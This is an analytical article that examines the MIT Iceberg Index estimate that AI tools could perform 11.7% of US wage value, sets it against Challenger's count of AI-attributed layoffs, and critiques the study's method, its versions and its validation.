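# The MIT study that put AI's reach at 11.7% of US work, and its use in reports on layoffs

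## The study, the layoff count and the terms needed to read them

The Iceberg Index estimates how much paid work in the United States existing AI tools could perform. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Oak Ridge National Laboratory and public bodies in North Carolina and Utah published it in the autumn of 2025. Their national figure was 11.7% of wages, or about $1.2 trillion. From December 2025, reporters reported this figure alongside a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of job cuts for which US employers cited AI. The total for 2025 was 54,836.

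The study estimates what AI could do, in dollars of wages, while the layoff count records how many positions employers say they are cutting. Nobody derived either figure from the other, although placing them side by side can suggest that the job cuts are the first part of the 11.7%. Neither figure measures how many people have lost work because an AI system now does it.

### Who made the study, and when

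The index comes from Project Iceberg, which Ayush Chopra, a graduate student, leads in the Camera Culture group of the MIT Media Lab, according to MIT Media Lab's *Project Iceberg receives AI for Economic Opportunity grant from GitLab Foundation*. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) has ten authors, some of whom work outside MIT. Chopra, Santanu Bhattacharya and Ramesh Raskar are at MIT. Prasanna Balaprakash is a director at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory that houses the Frontier supercomputer. DeAndrea Salvador lists the North Carolina General Assembly, a national task force on state AI policy and MIT, while Teddy Wright and Alice Schwarze work in Utah's Office of AI Policy. The other three list only the project.

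The paper's authors include state officials, which makes sense because the paper is meant for governments that must decide where to spend on training and infrastructure. It presents the index as a planning tool for them.

Quartz dates the first unveiling of the index to August 2025. The copy of the paper on MIT's site is dated 16 October 2025, and the authors posted it to arXiv, a public server for research papers, the same month. The study became news only on Wednesday 26 November. The next morning, Smith (2025), in *MIT report*, reported for Fortune that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah had already begun using the platform.

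The two copies differ slightly in wording. Chopra and colleagues subtitled the one on MIT's site "Measuring Workforce Exposure in the AI Economy" and the one on arXiv "Measuring Skills-centered Exposure in the AI Economy". The MIT copy also refers in several places to "jobs" where the arXiv copy has "tasks" or "skills". These edits are small, but readers need the distinction between jobs and tasks or skills to understand the 11.7% figure.

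Two AI developers have supported the project in kind. In the paper's acknowledgements, the team thanks Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, for credits to use its software, and Oak Ridge for computing time. In 2026 the GitLab Foundation awarded the team $250,000 to extend the index to individual ZIP codes. The award includes six months of technical collaboration with OpenAI engineers.

### The firm behind the layoff count

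Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm. Outplacement is a service that employers buy for people they are laying off: counselling, help with the search for a new job, coaching for interviews. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *About us* traces the business to James E. Challenger, who lost a job in 1961, found little help on offer and founded the company in 1966. (Fox Business' *Challenger Thrives in Challenging Economy* gives 1962.)

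The firm had tracked layoff announcements for years for its own use, because its work came from them. The press discovered the tally in January 1993, when Sears had just announced plans to lay off 50,000 people and IBM was about to announce the first layoffs in its history. Reporters had no ready figure to put the cuts in context. "Every reporter needed to hang their stories on some data," John Challenger, the founder's son and by then chief executive, later told Fox Business. They called the firm, and its job-cuts report has been regular economic news ever since. The tally is still compiled by a private company that sells services to employers who are cutting staff. Challenger objected to the idea that bad times for workers are good times for the business, and compared it to saying a hospital is happy to see more patients.

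The report appears monthly. The annual figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026), published on 8 January 2026. December added only 142 cuts to the AI total, so reporters could already cite nearly 55,000 before the year ended. In the firm's *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), AI was the leading reason for job cuts for the fifth month in a row.

### Tasks, skills and jobs

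In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, the labour economist Autor (2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and skills as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Skills produce output only when the worker applies them to a task. For example, a bookkeeping clerk whose task is to match order forms with invoices and record the amounts may use arithmetic skills to notice that a total is wrong.

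A job is one position with one employer, such as a single clerk's, and includes all the tasks done for that salary. An occupation is a group of similar jobs. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), employers had 1,373,680 bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks on their payrolls in May 2025.

The study takes its descriptions of occupations from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors through a grant to North Carolina's Department of Commerce. O*NET has full data on 923 occupations, the same number that the study covers. It groups more than 19,000 task statements under about 2,000 detailed work activities, which fall under 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones, such as "Getting Information". It also lists skills and areas of knowledge, with ratings of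 how important each is to an occupation and what level of it the work requires. The Department of Labor collects the data through continuing surveys of workers in each occupation and sometimes also consults occupational experts.

O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks, including reconciling bank transactions, preparing payroll, issuing bills, answering telephones and taking cash to the bank. A few are dated, such as operating typewriters or comparing computer printouts with journals kept by hand. The seven essential skills are much more general and include mathematics, reading comprehension and active listening. Accounting is listed under knowledge. Many occupations require mathematics or reading comprehension, so a judgement that AI can supply part of one of these skills applies to many jobs besides bookkeeping. The profile also describes a typical clerk,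 while the work in a particular office may be mostly payroll or mostly telephone calls.

### Exposure and displacement

Exposure is the overlap between what a job requires and what AI can technically do. Chopra and colleagues call this "technical exposure". If a vendor starts selling an AI tool that reads invoices, matches them to orders and posts the amounts, a clerk who does that work becomes more exposed, even if nobody at the clerk's firm has done anything. Chopra and colleagues compare their index to a map of earthquake zones, which marks where the risk lies without predicting when an earthquake will happen.

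Other researchers define exposure slightly differently. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) defines occupational exposure in terms of the tasks people can do much faster, at comparable quality, with help from an AI system. A task could meet that definition with a worker still in charge of it. The paper agrees with the Iceberg paper on the main point, that exposure is not the same as displacement or adoption and is not a forecast of wages.

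What happens to the clerk depends on the employer. The firm may never buy the tool, or it may buy it and have the clerk spend the time saved on chasing late payers. It may decide not to replace a second clerk who retires, because the tool now covers that work. Or it may dismiss someone. Displacement means the actual loss of a job, or of a hire the employer would have made, because AI does the work, so only the last two outcomes count. The study's own examples are milder. It predicts that financial analysts will remain even if AI can process many of their documents, and it describes nurses who gain time for patients once software handles the hospital paperwork.

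Cost is one reason a person may keep doing a task that a machine can do. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used industrial robots extensively to build cars in Japan but far more sparingly in India, where labour was cheaper. A firm with a low-paid clerk and a messy filing system may likewise find that the clerk costs less than the invoice tool. Machines can also take over one part of a job and make the rest more productive. Airport kiosks took over the printing of boarding passes, while computers let gate agents quickly find a stranded passenger another flight.

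*Who Uses AI?* (2026) separates exposure, adoption, use and displacement, and warns against treating use as displacement. Records of chatbot conversations might show that bookkeepers often consult AI, but not what share of their working time it had taken over, or whether their employers wanted fewer bookkeepers as a result. The harm from displacement also varies from person to person. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) cites research that considers exposure together with workers' capacity to adapt, and concludes that exposure alone "does not map cleanly onto vulnerability". Two bookkeepers with the same duties have the same exposure, even if only one of them could easily find another job.

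### Why a share of wages is not a share of workers

The 11.7% is a share of wage value, meaning the pay attached to a set of skills or tasks, summed over the workers who use them. Better-paid work therefore counts for more. The table shows how much a group's share of wages can differ from its share of workers. Each wage share is the number of workers in the group times their mean pay, divided by the same product for all occupations. The figures are for May 2025 and come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics.

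| Occupations | Workers | Mean annual pay | Share of workers | Share of wages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer and mathematical | 5,260,110 | $120,080 | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Food preparation and serving | 13,680,750 | $37,150 | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,373,680 | $53,560 | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Food service employs well over twice as many people as computing, but its workers earn less in total. The real gap in total pay is probably wider, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics generally calculates annual pay as if everyone worked 2,080 hours a year, and many restaurant workers are part-time.

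Wage value also counts parts of jobs. Suppose ten clerks each earn $50,000, and a tool can perform work worth a fifth of each salary. The exposed wage value is $100,000, or 20% of the payroll. That equals two full salaries, but it is spread across all ten jobs, and the employer could respond by cutting two posts, cutting none, or taking on more customers with the same staff. So it would be a mistake to apply 11.7% to the 151 million workers in the study and conclude that AI can replace nearly 18 million people.

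### What an announced job cut is

The Challenger figure counts whole positions, but only those that employers say they plan to cut. Suppose the clerk's employer, a large company, announces that it will cut 200 back-office jobs over two years and cites AI as the reason. Challenger counts these as 200 announced job cuts and files them under artificial intelligence because of the stated reason, which makes them AI-attributed cuts.

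CME Group, a financial exchange operator that publishes a guide to the report, cautions that the report does not separate cuts due soon from cuts that are years away, or layoffs from attrition, where people leave and the employer does not replace them. The 200 clerks in the announcement might all retire rather than be laid off. CME Group also notes that some cuts may never take place if circumstances change, so some of the clerks' posts may survive if business picks up. The count also leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer period. A company that cuts its bookkeepers one or two at a time adds nothing to the total, even if an AI tool now does all their tasks.

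## How the study calculates what AI can do

Chopra and colleagues calculate the 11.7% figure by comparing the skills that American workers use with the AI tools that already exist. They use a language model to assess which tools can perform which skills, then add up the wages attached to the skills that at least one tool can perform. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding when a tool counts as performing a skill.

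### The workers and their skills

The team takes its data on skills from O*NET. For each of O*NET's 923 occupations, it uses ratings of 41 work activities, such as analysing data, 35 skills, such as programming and critical thinking, and 33 areas of knowledge, such as economics and accounting. O*NET rates each item's importance from 1 to 5 and the level required from 0 to 7. Mathematics may be as important to a bookkeeper as to an engineer, for example, but the engineer needs a higher level of it. The team also uses O*NET's written descriptions of tasks and daily work, and its categories for education, working conditions and physical demands.

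Each occupation has 109 rated items, but Chopra and colleagues refer to more than 32,000 distinct skills, so nearly all of these must be narrower than "mathematics" or "critical thinking". They do not list these narrower skills. The importance ratings they describe apply to the 109 broad items, and they do not explain how much weight a narrow skill gets relative to a broad one.

Wages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, which gives the number of people in each occupation and their median wage, by state and metropolitan area. It covers about 134 million wage and salary workers. The American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to households, adds people's county of residence, age, education, industry and how they commute. The study's figures of 151 million workers and 3,000 counties come from this household survey. It counts 17 million more people than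 the employer survey, probably in large part because it includes the self-employed. Chopra and colleagues do not explain what wage they assign to these extra workers.

The study uses median wages, so occupations with a few very high earners count for less in the index than their true payroll would justify. If four people in an occupation earn $50,000 each and a fifth earns $150,000, the median is $50,000. Multiplying that by five gives $250,000, but the five people actually earn $350,000. The difference may matter in finance, where the study finds much of the exposure.

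The team uses these sources to build a digital copy of the workforce, with one record for each of the 151 million workers. Each record lists the worker's occupation, skills, tasks and location.

### The catalogue of AI tools

The second list has more than 13,000 tools from three places. Some are implementations of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to other software, so that a model can search a company's files or query its database. Chopra and colleagues class these as software development tools. Others come from Zapier, a commercial service that links programs so that an event in one triggers an action in another. For example, an emailed invoice could create an entry in an accounting package. The rest come from the OpenTools directory, the team's source for specialised applications.

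Many connectors of this kind do little by themselves. Software that adds a row to a spreadsheet existed long before language models, but the catalogue includes it because a language model can now supply the row's contents. The study therefore estimates what a language model could do with the tools available to it, which is more than it could do in a chat window.

The total of 13,000 tools is less informative than it looks, because many of them may do the same thing. Once one tool covers a skill, adding similar ones may not raise the index. The three sources also miss some tools. For example, a public directory would not normally list a claims-handling system that an insurer built for its own staff, even if that system did a lot of work.

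Chopra and colleagues describe the catalogue as "production-ready" and say it covers systems "deployed in enterprise contexts". "Production-ready" fits the sources better, because a directory entry shows that a tool is available but not that any business has installed it.

### Matching tools to skills

With 13,000 tools and thousands of skills there are far too many pairs for people to judge one by one, so the team gave most of the work to a language model. The method is in-context learning, which means putting worked examples into the model's instructions instead of retraining it. The examples came from 600 occupations for which people had already linked tasks to skills. The team held back another 300 occupations for validation, to see whether the model could make such links where it had not been given the answer. (Together these make 900 of the 923 occupations. Chopra and colleagues do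 not mention the other 23.)

The model then used each tool's description and accompanying data to predict which skills the tool could perform. People reviewed the predictions, corrected systematic errors and checked uncertain cases. The result is a large grid of tools and skills, which the team calls a capability matrix.

For example, a tool's description might read "extracts amounts from invoices and posts them to the ledger". The model might reasonably link this tool to recording information and processing information. It might also link it to mathematics, because the tool adds up totals. That link would have a large effect, since so many occupations use mathematics.

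Chopra and colleagues do not name the model or report how accurate it was on the 300 validation occupations. They also do not say how many reviewers there were or how many predictions the reviewers changed. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell how much the 11.7% would change if a different model or group of reviewers did the matching.

Even a high score on the 300 occupations would not show that the model can label software correctly. It practised on descriptions of human occupations and then had to read descriptions of software, which are often written by people who want others to use it. A correct label also shows only what a tool is for, not how well it works. If a vendor advertises automatic reconciliation of bank accounts, the right label is some accounting skill, even if the tool gets a third of the accounts wrong. Reviewers could have found such errors by running the tools,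 but Chopra and colleagues describe no such trials.

### When a skill counts as automatable

The study turns the grid into a measure of exposure by treating a skill as automatable if "tools exist that language models can use to perform relevant tasks". Elsewhere, Chopra and colleagues add that AI must have shown the capability "in at least one context", so one suitable tool from any industry is enough.

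The rule is attractive because it ties each claim about AI to a product that exists. Earlier measures of exposure often relied on people or language models to estimate what AI could do in general. This rule uses a narrower test, which is whether somebody has built a tool that would let a model do the work.

It is less clear how much of the work the tool has to do to count. A skill such as mathematics supports many tasks, from checking a restaurant bill to pricing a pension fund, and a tool for one of them might be useless for the others. O*NET's level ratings could help, because they distinguish a clerk's arithmetic from an actuary's mathematics. Chopra and colleagues list these ratings among their data but do not mention them when they describe the calculation. If the calculation leaves them out, a tool that does simple sums could count towards the exposure of both occupations.

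The study also uses the term "automatability score", which suggests a scale, but its rule reads as a yes or a no. A skill that tools cover in part could count as 0.3 or 0.6 on a scale but would count as 1 under a yes-or-no rule, which would give a higher total from the same tools. The study's description fits either approach.

### From skills to a share of wages

Chopra and colleagues explain the final calculation only in words. The paper's one formula is for a separate measure of how far a state's exposure is concentrated in a few industries. They say the index for an occupation weights each skill by its importance, automatability score and prevalence, and gives a value between 0 and 100%. MIT Media Lab's *Project Iceberg* describes the index as an overlap of skills "weighted by wage value". The two lines below are a reconstruction from these descriptions and may differ from the calculation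 in the team's software.

*Exposure of an occupation* = the sum of (importance × automatability) over its skills ÷ the sum of importance over its skills

*Index for a state or the country* = the sum of (workers × wage × exposure) over all occupations ÷ the sum of (workers × wage) over all occupations

Chopra and colleagues do not define "prevalence". In the reconstruction, it means the number of workers, which is used on the second line. If it instead means how common a skill is across the economy, it belongs on the first line and would change the score of every occupation.

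A hypothetical economy has two occupations. Occupation A has four skills: recording information (importance 4), processing information (3), negotiating (4) and training others (3). The importance ratings add up to 14. Tools exist for the first two skills, which account for 7 of the 14, so occupation A's exposure is 50%. No tool covers any of the skills in occupation B, so its exposure is 0%.

| | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Exposure | Exposed pay |
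|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Occupation A | 100 | $60,000 | $6 million | 50% | $3 million |
| Occupation B | 300 | $40,000 | $12 million | 0% | $0 |
| Both | 400 | | $18 million | 16.7% | $3 million |

The index for this economy is $3 million out of $18 million, or 16.7%. But AI cannot fully do any of the 400 jobs, because workers in occupation A still have to negotiate and train people. A quarter of the workers are in an exposed occupation, and the average exposure per worker is 12.5%. The index is higher than that average because workers in occupation A earn more than the others.

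If a new tool then covered a tenth of the weighted skills in occupation B, it would add $1.2 million of exposed pay and raise the index to 23.3%, although it would cover only a small part of any one job. A national figure of 11.7% could likewise come from very high exposure in a few occupations or slight exposure in nearly all of them, which would mean quite different things for workers. Chopra and colleagues similarly explain in their FAQ that a score of 12% for a single occupation represents skills worth 12% of its wage value, "not 12% of jobs".

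The exposed pay is also notional. No employer pays someone in occupation A $30,000 for handling information and $30,000 for everything else. The formula splits the salary according to how important each skill is, not how much time it takes. If people in occupation A spend one hour of an eight-hour day on recording and processing, a perfect tool would free 12.5% of their time, but the index would still count 50% of their pay. The index can also count too little pay when a skill of modest importance fills most of the day. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by wages hides differences between tasks within an occupation and ignores how secure or independent a job is.

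Some of the published totals are hard to reproduce. Chopra and colleagues value the US labour market at $9.4 trillion and report that 11.7% of it is $1.2 trillion, but the calculation gives $1.1 trillion. The abstract of the later copy gives the total as "over $9.4 trillion", and a total of about $9.8 trillion would remove the discrepancy. They also write of index values "averaging 11.7%", so it is unclear whether 11.7% is a share of all US wages or an average of the states' scores. The two would differ because a plain average gives Wyoming as much weight as California.

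The Surface Index is the same measure applied only to computing and technology occupations. Chopra and colleagues put it at 2.2% of wage value, or about $211 billion across 1.9 million workers. That comes to $111,000 per worker, not far below the mean pay in computer and mathematical occupations, so the index seems to count whole salaries rather than only the share paid for work AI could do. One of the paper's summaries fits this reading, since it refers to *occupations* representing 2% of wage value. The 1.9 million may instead be full-time equivalents, which express partial exposure as a number of whole jobs. If the Surface Index does count whole salaries while the 11.7% counts parts of them, the iceberg image, in which the hidden part is five times the size of the tip, is based on a comparison of two different quantities.

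In their introduction, Chopra and colleagues also write that AI can technically perform about 16% of classified labour tasks. They do not show how they calculated this figure, and it does not appear in the appendix they cite for it. It could be consistent with the 11.7% figure, since 16% is a share of tasks and 11.7% is a share of wages, but they do not explain how the two are related.

### What the simulation adds

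The project includes a supercomputer simulation of 151 million workers, but the published figure of 11.7% does not depend on its results. News readers could easily think the simulation found that AI can do 11.7% of these workers' work.

The simulation is an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated individuals, or agents, follow rules and react to one another. Chopra and colleagues call theirs a Large Population Model. It runs on software called AgentTorch, using thousands of processors on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Each of the 151 million worker records becomes an agent. The team then adds assumptions about how mature the technology is, how fast firms adopt it and how regions differ. A state government could change a training programme, an incentive or a regulation in the model and run it again to compare outcomes.

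If hundreds of firms in one county bought the invoice tool, some of their clerks in a simulation would lose hours or jobs and apply for other work that needs similar skills. People already doing that work would face more competition, and local shops might sell less. MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026) calls these chains of reactions feedback loops. Its main example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when faster test results led people to change their behaviour sooner, which altered the spread of the disease.

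The baseline index includes none of this, so an occupation's exposure is the same whether every firm buys the tool or none does. If the reconstruction above is right, anyone with the finished grid of tools and skills could calculate the national figure in a spreadsheet with 923 rows. Chopra and colleagues write that their paper establishes the baseline and that simulation results "will be presented in future work".

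An appendix to the paper seems to contradict this by listing the likelihood of adoption across industries as the third of the index's four components. However, the appendix describes data for the other three components and none for adoption. The main text states that the baseline makes no assumptions about adoption, so the list probably describes the whole project, including the simulations to come.

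The project does not appear to have published any of those simulation results since. The MIT Media Lab article dated 19 February 2026 repeats the 2.2% and 11.7% figures but reports no scenarios or forecasts. It describes the index in stronger terms than the paper does, as a measure of how exposure compounds across workers, firms and regions, but the simulation would be needed to show that compounding. Tennessee's 2026 AI Action Plan names the index as the framework for monitoring AI's effect on the state's workforce.

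Chopra and colleagues cite earlier uses of their models to study epidemics, bird flu and supply chains as evidence that the method works. The reference for supply chains is in fact a study of delaying second doses of Covid-19 vaccine. None of this earlier work concerns employers deciding whether to replace staff with software. A model that predicts how people respond to an infection could still be wrong about how a firm responds to a cheaper way of processing invoices.

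### Assumptions behind the baseline

The baseline requires no guesses about adoption, but it depends on other assumptions. The most important is that a tool that can perform a skill in one occupation can also perform it in others, so the index counts that skill as exposed in other occupations that use it.

There is a good argument for assuming that AI skills carry over from the industry where they first appeared to others. A language model that can summarise one kind of document can usually summarise another. Chopra and colleagues point out that tools developed for coding have also turned out to handle document processing, financial analysis and routine administration.

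But sharing a skill does not make two jobs equally easy to automate. A tool that posts invoices for an online shop may fail in a hospital, where bills depend on insurers' codes, patient records are confidential and some software is decades old. Clerks in both places use the same skill in O*NET's terms. Chopra and colleagues concede that their assumption sets an upper bound and may overestimate exposure in the near term if adapting tools to a new field is harder than they assumed. They plan to vary the assumption in later simulations. If the figure fell sharply when skills transferred only between similar occupations, most of the 11.7% would be extrapolation.

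The second choice is to leave out robots. Chopra and colleagues restrict the analysis to digital tools that do technical and cognitive work, because data on robot adoption are still immature. They at one point describe their 13,000 tools as spanning "software, cognitive, and physical capabilities", but the three sources they name are collections of software, and the published results don't include physical automation. Although their paper opens with AI taking over quality control in car plants, the exposure it reports in manufacturing states comes mainly from administration and coordination, such as the work of a plant's purchasing office.

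Leaving out robots lowers the index. The method seems to include the wages of cooks, cleaners and builders in the total that exposed wages are divided by, while counting none of their physical skills as exposed.

The calculation doesn't include cost or the quality of the output either. A tool that costs more to run than the clerk earns counts for as much as one that is nearly free. If a tool handles 1,000 invoices a month and gets 95% of them right, somebody must find the 50 mistakes, and may have to check all 1,000 invoices if the tool doesn't flag the likely errors. The skill still counts as automatable under the study's rule, but the firm saves much less than the wage value implies. Chopra and colleagues say that quality thresholds will affect what happens in practice, and they plan to add results from benchmarks such as GDPval, which test the quality of AI work directly.

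These omissions are defensible in a measure of technical capability, because prices change quickly and an index that included them would need constant revision. But the omissions make the figure a poor guide to what employers will do, since most employers would ask about cost and quality first.

The team assembled its catalogue in 2025, and the February 2026 article repeated the same percentages. The 11.7% doesn't account for later tools or for better models using the old ones, so an updated figure could well be higher.

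### Both a maximum and a conservative estimate

Chopra and colleagues call the baseline a measure of "maximum technical exposure", but also say it provides "conservative estimates of immediate exposure". These descriptions seem at odds, because a maximum is an upper limit and a conservative estimate probably errs on the low side.

The 11.7% figure is a maximum because the study counts a skill after one demonstration in one setting, counts it elsewhere too, and deducts nothing for cost, errors or firms that never adopt the tools. The figure is conservative about which tools it covers, because the team included tools that people can already use and left out robots and abilities that the most advanced models have shown only in tests.

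The descriptions so far are compatible, because one can estimate the most that today's listed tools might do while knowing that AI as a whole can do more. Similarly, a surveyor can work out how many houses would fit on a builder's land without knowing how many the builder could put up after buying more.

Chopra and colleagues write that the index is conservative for the near term, but also that the transfer of skills may make it too high. The restricted catalogue lowers the figure and the generous rule raises it. The paper contains no estimate of the size of either effect, so nobody can tell from the method alone whether the figure is too high or too low. It would therefore be wrong to present 11.7% as the least that AI can do, on the grounds that the estimate is conservative, or as the most, on the grounds that it is a maximum.

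### What changed between the versions

The copy on the project's own site, which has the wording about jobs, is the earlier one, dated 16 October. Chopra and colleagues submitted the paper to arXiv on 29 October with a title that still referred to "Workforce Exposure". The second arXiv version, which replaced the first, has the "Skills-centered" title and the wording about skills and tasks.

The clearest change is in a summary of the results for the technology sector. In October, Chopra and colleagues wrote that headlines focus on "tech layoffs", which affect occupations with only 2% of wage value. In the revision, they changed "tech layoffs" to "tech skills". They made similar edits throughout the text, changing "jobs shift" to "skills and tasks shift" in a statement about when retraining matters, and technology "jobs" to technology "tasks" in the description of what the Surface Index covers.

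The team seems to have made some of the replacements mechanically. They changed "jobs" to "tasks" in a sentence stating that technology jobs account for a small share of employment, which no longer makes sense because employment is a count of people in jobs. In another sentence, they replaced "work" with "skills and tasks", leaving "skills and tasks itself is changing".

Both versions have the same data sources, rule for automatability and headline percentages. The revision's wording is closer to what the method always measured, and it drops some phrases that invited readers to think of layoffs. Chopra and colleagues give no reason in the paper for the edits, but the edits reflect thinking that the lead author has since published. In *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up*, Chopra (2026) argues that jobs are bundles of skills, that AI takes over some of those skills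 before others, and that anyone who watches only jobs will notice the change late.

"Skills" describes what the index counts better than "jobs" does, but it is still not quite exact. Chopra and colleagues define the index in one place by the wage value of skills and in another by the wage value of tasks, as if the two were the same. Autor distinguishes between them, and the tools in the catalogue perform tasks, such as posting an invoice. Chopra and colleagues infer from these tasks that the tools have a skill, then extend that inference to every occupation that uses the skill.

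The revised version keeps one reference to lost jobs, a statement that AI restructuring was linked to more than 100,000 job losses in 2025. Neither version gives a source beside it. The figure is nearly twice the Challenger count for the whole year.

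## What the study found and how it checked its results

Chopra and colleagues report national figures of 2.2% for technology occupations and 11.7% for a much wider range of work, along with scores for the states. They say two checks against outside data validate the method. Neither check tests the 11.7% figure, and in one of them both sets of data may have come from O*NET.

### Technology work and the wider economy

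The 2.2% and the 11.7% are both estimates of what AI could do, based on the same comparison of skills and tools. The 2.2% covers only technology occupations, while the 11.7% covers many more kinds of job. The paper's summary presents them as an iceberg, with the 2.2% as "visible AI adoption" and the 11.7% as the part under the water. But the study didn't measure adoption to get the 2.2%, so the figure doesn't show how much AI is already used.

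The $211 billion corresponds to 1.9 million workers, too few to be everyone in the occupations the Surface Index covers, such as software engineers, data scientists, analysts and program managers. Computer and mathematical occupations alone employ 5.26 million people, who earn about $632 billion. The 1.9 million is therefore more likely a count of full-time equivalents, and AI tools can perform about a third of computing work by wage value. Workers in all other occupations earn about 94% of wages, and the paper's figures imply that 10% to 12% of their work is exposed, measured the same way. That is an average across jobs as different as accounting and cooking, so exposure in some occupations must be far higher.

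The estimate for the rest of the economy is a range because Chopra and colleagues don't make clear whether the 11.7% includes technology. They write at one point that they get 11.7% by applying the method to occupations "beyond the technology sector", which would make the total for all work 13.9%. Elsewhere they refer to the "full Iceberg Index", define it over all 923 occupations and report that finance and technology dominate Virginia's score. If the 11.7% does include technology, the share outside technology is 9.5%, or 4.3 times the technology share, and the paper's "five times larger" is a little too high. The Virginia example is weaker evidence than it looks, because it sorts work by industry, so an accountant at a software company would count under technology. Even so, including technology fits the index's definition better.

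The study's $1.2 trillion is 12.8% of a $9.4 trillion labour market, not 11.7%. This mismatch more likely comes from rounding, or from a labour market total that is too low, than from 11.7% being a plain average of the states' scores and 12.8% being the share of national wages. For the averaging explanation to hold, states with large economies would have to score well above small ones, and the team found almost no such relationship. The percentage is probably safer to quote than the dollar figure.

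### How the states compare

The Surface Index is highest in Washington, at 4.2%, followed by Virginia at 3.6% and California at 3.0%. It is lowest in Guam, at 0.2%. Eighteen states and territories are above the average and 36 are below it, as one would expect when a few places have most of the software companies.

The Iceberg Index varies much less. Tennessee scores 11.6%, Iowa 12.22% and Virginia 12.48%. South Dakota, North Carolina and Utah score higher than Virginia, and Delaware scores higher than California, but Chopra and colleagues don't give these states' values. They attribute the high scores of Delaware and South Dakota to large financial and administrative sectors.

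The paper gives two values for Ohio, 11.8% and 11.34%. Ohio is above both Tennessee and the national figure at the higher value, but below both at the lower one. The difference is about half a percentage point, which is two fifths of the distance between the lowest and highest state values that the paper discusses.

Chopra and colleagues highlight states with a low Surface Index and a high Iceberg Index, and call this gap "automation surprise". Their main example is Tennessee, where the Surface Index is 1.3% and the Iceberg Index is 11.6%. They argue that officials in such states see few technology jobs, conclude that AI will mostly affect other places, and prepare for robots in factories while the exposed work is in accounts departments. This may well be true of some officials, but the paper includes no survey of what officials expect, so the surprise is the team's assumption.

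The size of a state's gap mostly reflects how scarce technology jobs are there, because the Iceberg Index is nearly the same in every state. If it were exactly 12% everywhere, Tennessee's gap would be 10.7 points and Washington's would be 7.8, only because Washington has more programmers. The useful part of the finding is that states without much of a technology industry still have about as much exposed work, relative to their wages, as states that have one.

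### How concentrated the exposure is

Two states with the same score may have their exposed work in different industries. A state government can talk to a few large employers if most of that work is in banking, but it has to deal with hospitals, warehouses, insurers and town halls if the work is spread over all of them. Chopra and colleagues measure this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. They square each industry's share of a state's exposed wages and add up the squares. With shares in per cent, the index runs from near 0 to 10,000.

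Suppose seven industries in one state each have a seventh of the exposed wages, or about 14.3%. The square of 14.3 is about 204, and the seven squares add up to roughly 1,429. In a second state, finance and technology have 28% each and eight other industries have 5.5% each. The two large industries add 784 each and the eight small ones about 30 each, for a total of 1,810. The second state scores higher, even though it has more industries, because squaring gives extra weight to large shares.

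The states' actual scores range from 1,422 to 1,895. The team divides the states into thirds and labels each third, from "most distributed" to "most concentrated". Iowa, at 1,463, is in the first group, and Delaware, at 1,741, is just inside the last, which starts at 1,738.

The states differ less than these labels suggest. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equally large industries that would produce it. That number is about 7.0 for the most distributed state and 5.3 for the most concentrated, with Iowa at 6.8 and Delaware at 5.7, so exposure is fairly widely spread in every state. The highest score of any state is 1,895, which means no two industries can have more than about 62% of a state's exposed wages between them. The paper describes Virginia's exposure as "dominated by just two sectors", but a plan covering only those two would miss at least 38% of it.

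### The check against career moves

The index depends on O*NET's profiles describing each occupation fairly. To test this, Chopra and colleagues turned the profiles into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the profiles are similar. They scored the similarity of all 425,503 possible pairs of the 923 occupations. Then they checked whether workers commonly move between the most similar occupations, as a bookkeeping clerk might move to payroll. They report a success rate of 85%.

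The paper describes this 85% in two incompatible ways. The text describes it as the share of common career moves that the method identified as similar pairs (recall), but the chart's caption describes it as the share of similar pairs that turned out to be career moves (precision). Suppose workers commonly move between 100 pairs of occupations, and the method marks 1,000 pairs as similar, including 85 of those 100. Its recall is 85%, but its precision is 8.5%. A method that marked all 425,503 pairs as similar would have perfect recall, but it wouldn't distinguish similar occupations from different ones.

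The team probably meant recall. The text uses that word, and the chart is a pie with slices for high, medium and low similarity, which suits shares of all career moves because they add up to 100%. Precision figures for three separate groups need not. But a recall of 85% is impressive only if the method marks few pairs as similar. The text refers to the "top percentile" of pairs, which would be about 4,255 pairs and a demanding test. The caption instead sets the cut-off at a similarity score above 80% and doesn't say how many pairs pass it. The result would be much less impressive if a third of all pairs did.

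A more serious problem is the source of the career moves. Chopra and colleagues describe them as observed moves and as "ground truth" independent of their framework. Their reference and the caption both give O*NET as the source, but the files O*NET has published linking occupations do not record what workers did. The National Center for O*NET Development's *Career Changers Matrix* describes the older file as a list of up to ten related occupations that use similar skills and experience, to which workers "may transfer" with little extra preparation. The center's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that a newer file, Related Occupations, has replaced the older one.

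The newer links come from a calculation that Dahlke, Putka and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Developing Related Occupations for the O*NET Program*. An update by the National Center for O*NET Development (2024) used the same approach, and the O*NET source that Chopra and colleagues cite is also from 2024. Harris and Dahlke (2025) explain the arithmetic in *Updates to Related Occupations for the O*NET Program*. A language model turns O*NET's task statements and work activities into embeddings, and the program compares them. It also compares the two occupations' knowledge ratings and lists of job titles, and gives the three results equal weight. Staff then review the lists that have changed. In the 2025 update they replaced only 190 of the 6,350 links they reviewed, or 3%, so almost all the published links come straight from the calculation.

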